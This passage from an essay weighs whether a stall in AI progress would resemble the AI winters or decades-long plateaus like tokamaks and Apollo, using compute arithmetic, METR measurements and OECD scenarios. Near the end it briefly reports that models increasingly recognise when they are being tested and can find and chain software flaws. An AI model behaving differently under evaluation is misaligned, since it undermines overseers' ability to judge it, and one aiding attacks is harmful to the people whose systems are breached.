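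log₁₀(1.5 × 2.5 × 3) = 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.48 ≈ 1.05.

Spending contributes 0.40 of a step a year, so holding it flat would leave 0.65 if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. That is optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. With flat spending, compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve in proportion to the growth of compute, so they would improve 1.4-fold instead of 3-fold, and progress would fall to 0.32 of a step a year.

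| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Steps in ten years | Years to match five years at the present pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends | 11.25-fold | 10.5 | 5 |
| Flat spending, algorithms improve as before | 4.5-fold | 6.5 | 8 |
| Flat spending, algorithms slow with compute | 2.1-fold | 3.2 | 16 |

Even a spending cut need not stop progress for long. Halving spending sets progress back once, by 0.30 of a step. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that up in about five and a half months at the pace in the middle row, or eleven months at the pace in the last row.

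The largest difference between AI and both Apollo and the tokamaks is that AI can keep improving on a flat budget. The same money buys more compute each year, so an AI company can train a somewhat better model every year. A fusion laboratory whose budget stayed flat could not build a larger tokamak, and part of one would have been useless, so its record stood still. AI progress on a flat budget would look like a slowdown to anyone used to the pace of 2026, but capabilities would still be improving.

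The example covers only a stall in resources. Cheaper chips would not help much if returns stalled. The hardware factor could also shrink, since AI companies now fund most AI chip development.

### AI that does part of its own research

None of the seven technologies could help design its successor, but AI models already write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the next model. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company has made this the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

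The laboratories report fast progress. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose its tasks.

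Other evidence suggests the systems cannot yet do without those people. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and its agents ran on a model that Anthropic has since replaced.

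Whether such a loop can sustain itself depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose making algorithms twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and each doubling of efficiency takes *k* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months and *k* is 1.5, the next three take 9, 7 and 5 months, and progress speeds up without any new hardware. If *k* is 3, they take 18, 27 and 40 months, and progress slows. The second outcome is more likely if researchers also need the chips for experiments, because doubling the number of researchers then less than doubles their output. Genewein and colleagues write that nobody knows when such frictions will take hold, and that AI has only just begun to automate AI research.

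Even a fading feedback loop from automated research would be of some use in a stall. Unlike Apollo's engineers, automated researchers would not take their knowledge elsewhere, and a laboratory short of money could keep them working as long as it could pay for the chips and electricity.

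## Whether these stalls are a better guide than the AI winters

AI shares some features with technologies whose stalls lasted and some with those whose stalls ended, so these features don't settle which past cases it most resembles. Forecasters have had to pick comparisons anyway. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths that AI might take and pairs each with an older technology. It is an OECD working paper and does not represent the organisation's official views. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) drew on the same scenarios.

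### Four scenarios and their analogues

Each scenario makes a different assumption about how AI's time horizon will grow. The table gives the result for software tasks in mid-2030.

| Scenario | Assumption | Software tasks in 2030 | Analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The horizon stops at double its 2025 level | 4 hours | Airliner speed |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery |
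| Progress continues | Doublings keep their present pace | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | more than a month | DNA sequencing |

Researchers discovered new antibiotics quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then more slowly as they used up what their methods could easily find. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades. DNA sequencing became cheaper at an accelerating rate between 2000 and 2020 because new methods replaced old ones.

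Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. The experts they interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but some thought a stall plausible. The paper mentions the AI winters only in passing, as periods when new algorithms failed to appear.

The scenarios also end in 2030, when a stall that began in 2026 would be four years old. That is shorter than either AI winter or any plateau in the AI Impacts review. The stall would look the same whether it went on to last six years or sixty. The comparison with airliners suggests a stall of almost seventy years, but nothing in the stall scenario supports a particular length.

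### METR's measurements since the forecast

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, but AI systems seem to have passed the 4-hour ceiling before the paper came out in February 2026. METR's January table lists Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 320 minutes.

That comparison is not quite fair, because METR had changed its set of tasks. A ceiling of 4 hours implies a 2025 level of about 2 hours, but GPT-5, the leading model when Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, has a time horizon of 214 minutes on the newer tasks. Doubling that gives a ceiling of about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was below it, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed it in February with a time horizon of about 12 hours.

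Equal multiples of the time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't affect the comparison here, since 7 and 12 hours are both well above that range.

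A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems manage much shorter tasks inside those companies than on benchmarks. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. It still grew, so his data suggest a slowdown rather than a stall.

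METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November update states the main conclusion: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse when a task needs judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful.

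The kind of stall in the scenario, which begins soon after 2025 and leaves AI roughly where it was, has therefore not happened, though a later one still could. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI might advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau at a higher level than their table shows.

### The case for the AI winters

The AI winters happened in the same field, among people with the same goal. Researchers promised machines that could reason, their methods reached a limit, and funders lost patience. The ideas survived in papers and universities, so work could resume without rebuilding any factories. If scaling stopped yielding returns and the field had to wait for a new method, the stall would closely resemble both winters.

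One objection to using the AI winters as a guide is that the record is biased as well as tiny, since nobody would use the word "winter" for a field that never recovered. Defenders can reply that AI research is a single field with a continuous history, so its stalls were not picked from a long list of candidates. This is a fair reply to the charge of bias, but the sample is still tiny.

Another objection is that the field recovered each time with a new method, and neither logic programs nor expert systems regained their old place. If the reference class is methods instead of the whole field, neither case counts as a recovery. Neural networks are the best counterexample, since they fell out of favour more than once and returned when computers became fast enough to train large ones. A scaling stall might therefore end because scaling resumes or because something else replaces it, and forecasters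 need to decide which they are predicting.

Investment in expert systems in 1985 was also much smaller, at roughly $3 billion in today's prices, and the five largest investors in data centres plan to spend nearly 300 times as much this year. A university department could carry on through the second winter with ordinary computers, which kept getting faster because businesses and households were buying them, but no university could pay for a frontier training run now.

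### The case for the lasting plateaus

The long stalls are closer to today's AI in scale than the AI winters were, though even Apollo's total inflation-adjusted cost was less than half of what those five companies plan to spend this year. Like reactor builders, data-centre developers borrow heavily and depend on demand forecasts made long in advance. If AI stalled because investors stopped paying for the next step, tokamaks and Apollo would be better precedents than Lighthill's report on logic programs.

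The main weakness of this class is that its technologies were chosen because their stalls lasted for decades, so they can't show how often stalls last. The AI Impacts review partly addresses this, because a third of its plateaus lasted 27 years or more. But the review is biased towards records with flat stretches, so even that share may be too high.

The result also depends on what one measures. Airliner speed stalled while passenger numbers kept growing, and the OECD's other analogues have the same problem. Processor clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose more than a thousandfold between the mid-1970s and 2004 and has less than doubled since. Choosing clock speed instead of transistor count would make Moore's law an example of a stall. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell several thousandfold between 2007 and 2015, then only about halved over the next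 seven years.

Forecasters can measure AI in many ways, and the OECD alone scores it on nine abilities. The choice should depend on the question. Someone worried about losing control of AI needs to know what the best systems can do, and top speed is a reasonable counterpart to their capability. Growth in passengers is more relevant to concerns about jobs.

### Whether historical analogies console more than they inform

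The historian Adam Tooze objects to this whole approach because he thinks historical comparisons hide how new the current situation is. In *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026), he writes that people facing uncertainty look to history and come away with a story whose ending reassures them, often without saying so. Comparing a political movement to fascism recalls an enemy that lost, and comparing the AI race to the nuclear arms race recalls a danger that governments managed.

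Tooze was not writing about stalls, but his criticism applies to both classes. Each group has a motive to prefer the precedent that comforts it. Investors take comfort in the AI winters because the money came back, while people who fear advanced AI take comfort in the lasting plateaus because the dangerous systems might not arrive in their lifetimes.

In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Paul Krugman grants that it is odd to look to the past for guidance on something that has never existed, so he uses several episodes. Other writers rely on electrification, which took decades to raise productivity. Krugman gives equal weight to the boom that information technology produced in the 1990s and 2000s, which faded after about ten years, and to the boom after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technology. Using episodes with different outcomes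 makes it harder to choose a precedent because it is reassuring.

Tooze's point about novelty is harder to answer, because AI already helps to improve itself. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but it called these estimates very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. If the estimate is right, neither the stalled technologies nor the AI winters include a case like this. But people who reject every precedent still have to say how long a stall would last, and nobody can check their guess.

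### Stalls that societies choose

Some stalls are deliberate. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts review, argues that societies have repeatedly halted technologies for decades without collapse or tyranny. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not build another nuclear plant until 2023. They would probably have expected a war or an economic disaster. Instead, the country regulated the industry until new plants were uneconomic, and otherwise kept growing.

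Nuclear power is a weaker example than Heninger suggests, because American orders stopped mainly for lack of demand, and China and South Korea kept building reactors. The stalls in his other examples were more a matter of choice. Nobody has tested a larger nuclear bomb than the one the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. A Chinese court jailed the scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became babies, and rich countries almost never let researchers infect volunteers to test vaccines. The ban on supersonic flight over the United States has lasted 53 years.

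These halts lasted partly because few people stood to gain much by breaking them. AI is different for several reasons that Heninger acknowledges. Researchers can work from anywhere, anyone can copy a finished model, and whoever adopts powerful AI may gain a great deal. He replies that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and that large training runs are easy to track. American limits on advanced chips have already put a Chinese developer behind schedule, which gives his reply some support. Better algorithms would let people train the same model on fewer chips each year, but Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly once money and talent leave.

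Tooze adds an economic obstacle to a halt. He thinks stopping AI now would cause a stock market crash, whereas cancelling the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would not have. A government that wanted a halt would therefore do the least economic damage by imposing it after shares had already collapsed. A long AI stall might then begin with a loss of investment and continue because of government policy, much as the ban on supersonic flight outlasted the airlines' interest in Concorde.

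The best-known current proposal is Plan A in the scenario *AI 2040*, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Faster Please's *FP! Week In Review #41* objects mainly to its economic projections, in which output grows by 50% in 2032 and employment falls to 12%. Plan A would let companies keep spreading AI through the economy while governments held back its most dangerous abilities, so it would be a capability plateau without a deployment plateau. It would also be too short, at about 14 years, to count as lasting here.

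Most of Heninger's evidence concerns halts of around fifty years. But politicians can end such halts quickly. Trump's executive order, for example, began to reverse the ban on supersonic flight.

### Mixing the two classes

A forecaster does not have to choose one class. Suppose the chance that progress resumes within ten years is 0.8 if the AI winters are the right guide and 0.3 if the lasting plateaus are. These numbers are illustrations, though they are close to earlier estimates (3 in 4 for the winters, and 33% for plateaus that end at a constant rate). With a weight *w* on the winters, the chance is

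0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*.

Putting 70% of the weight on the winters gives 0.65, and putting 30% on them gives 0.45. Moving ten percentage points of weight between the two classes therefore changes the answer by only 0.05.

The weights should also change as a stall goes on. If ten years pass without recovery, that is much more surprising under the winters, where it had a chance of 0.2, than under the plateaus, where it had a chance of 0.7. Starting from 70/30, the new weight on the winters is

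(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 40%.

| Starting weight on the winters | Chance of resuming within ten years | Weight after ten years without progress | Chance for the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 100% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 11% | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 |

The last column assumes that the chances within each class stay the same. The forecast still falls, for the same reason as in the *s*/(*t* + *s*) rule, but the mixture also gives a usable forecast on the first day of a stall.

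The starting weight should also depend on the cause of the stall. The AI winters deserve more weight if the method reached its limit while money was still plentiful, and the lasting plateaus deserve more if the method still worked but nobody would pay for the next step. Even in the second case, AI could keep improving on a flat budget, which tokamaks could not do.

### What a lasting plateau would do to the case for catastrophe

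The choice of class matters less to the overall risk than one might expect. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10% if progress continues, and the chance of a stall at 30%. Suppose also that a stall removes the danger unless progress resumes within the decade. Then the total risk is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × *p* × 10%,

where *p* is the chance of resuming. With *p* at 0.65 the total is 9.0%, and with *p* at 0.45 it is 8.4%. Even the two pure classes give only 9.4% and 7.9%. People disagree about the 10% by far more than that. The class matters more once a stall has begun, when the same figures give 6.5% and 4.5%.

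A lasting plateau would remove the arguments that depend on speed, such as the claim that governments have only a year or two to act, or that a careful company must build superintelligence first because a careless rival is months behind. Depending on its cause, it could also undermine the prediction that AI will improve itself explosively. If laboratories had thousands of automated researchers at work and capabilities still didn't improve, that would be strong evidence that improvements had become too hard to find. A plateau caused by lack of money would be much weaker evidence against that prediction, because the feedback loop might start again once someone paid for the chips.

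The argument that people may be unable to control systems much more capable than themselves does not depend on when such systems arrive, so a plateau would only delay the danger. The stakes would be almost unchanged for those who care most about future generations, since a catastrophe in 2070 would destroy nearly as much of the future as one in 2030. The delay would reduce the danger only if people used it well. Safety researchers could study existing systems thoroughly, but they would not have the more capable ones they worry about, and their funding might shrink with the rest of the industry's.

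A deliberate halt could also end abruptly. If governments banned larger training runs for twenty years while computing power per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold each year, the same money would buy about 3,300 times as much computing power by the end. By Altman's logarithmic rule, that is 3.5 steps of progress, one for each tenfold increase. This is more than three years' worth at today's pace, and a developer could take all of it in one training run. Chips might improve more slowly without AI companies as customers, which would make the jump smaller.

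Other dangers require no further progress because they come from abilities that AI already has. In *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues* (Krugman, 2026), Azhar, a technology writer and investor, discusses a recent hack of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. He explains that models are now good enough to find many software flaws quickly and combine them into attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

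Some of these dangers could grow during a plateau, because the price of a given level of ability would probably keep falling. Even if only chips improved, by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same task would cost about 58 times less after ten years. Attackers who cannot afford today's best models could then use equivalent ones, and criminals could run them in large numbers.

Defenders would gain from the same fall in price. Programmers could search their own code with models as good as the attackers' and fix what they found, and each repair would last longer because the attackers' models would have stopped improving. Biological defence would be harder, since a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Bengio and colleagues describe how models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a stall would also give evaluators time to deal with this problem.

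How much a plateau helps also depends on when it starts. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. If METR is right, AI would be more capable than it is now when it levels off, and more of the dangers that a plateau is supposed to postpone would already have arrived.
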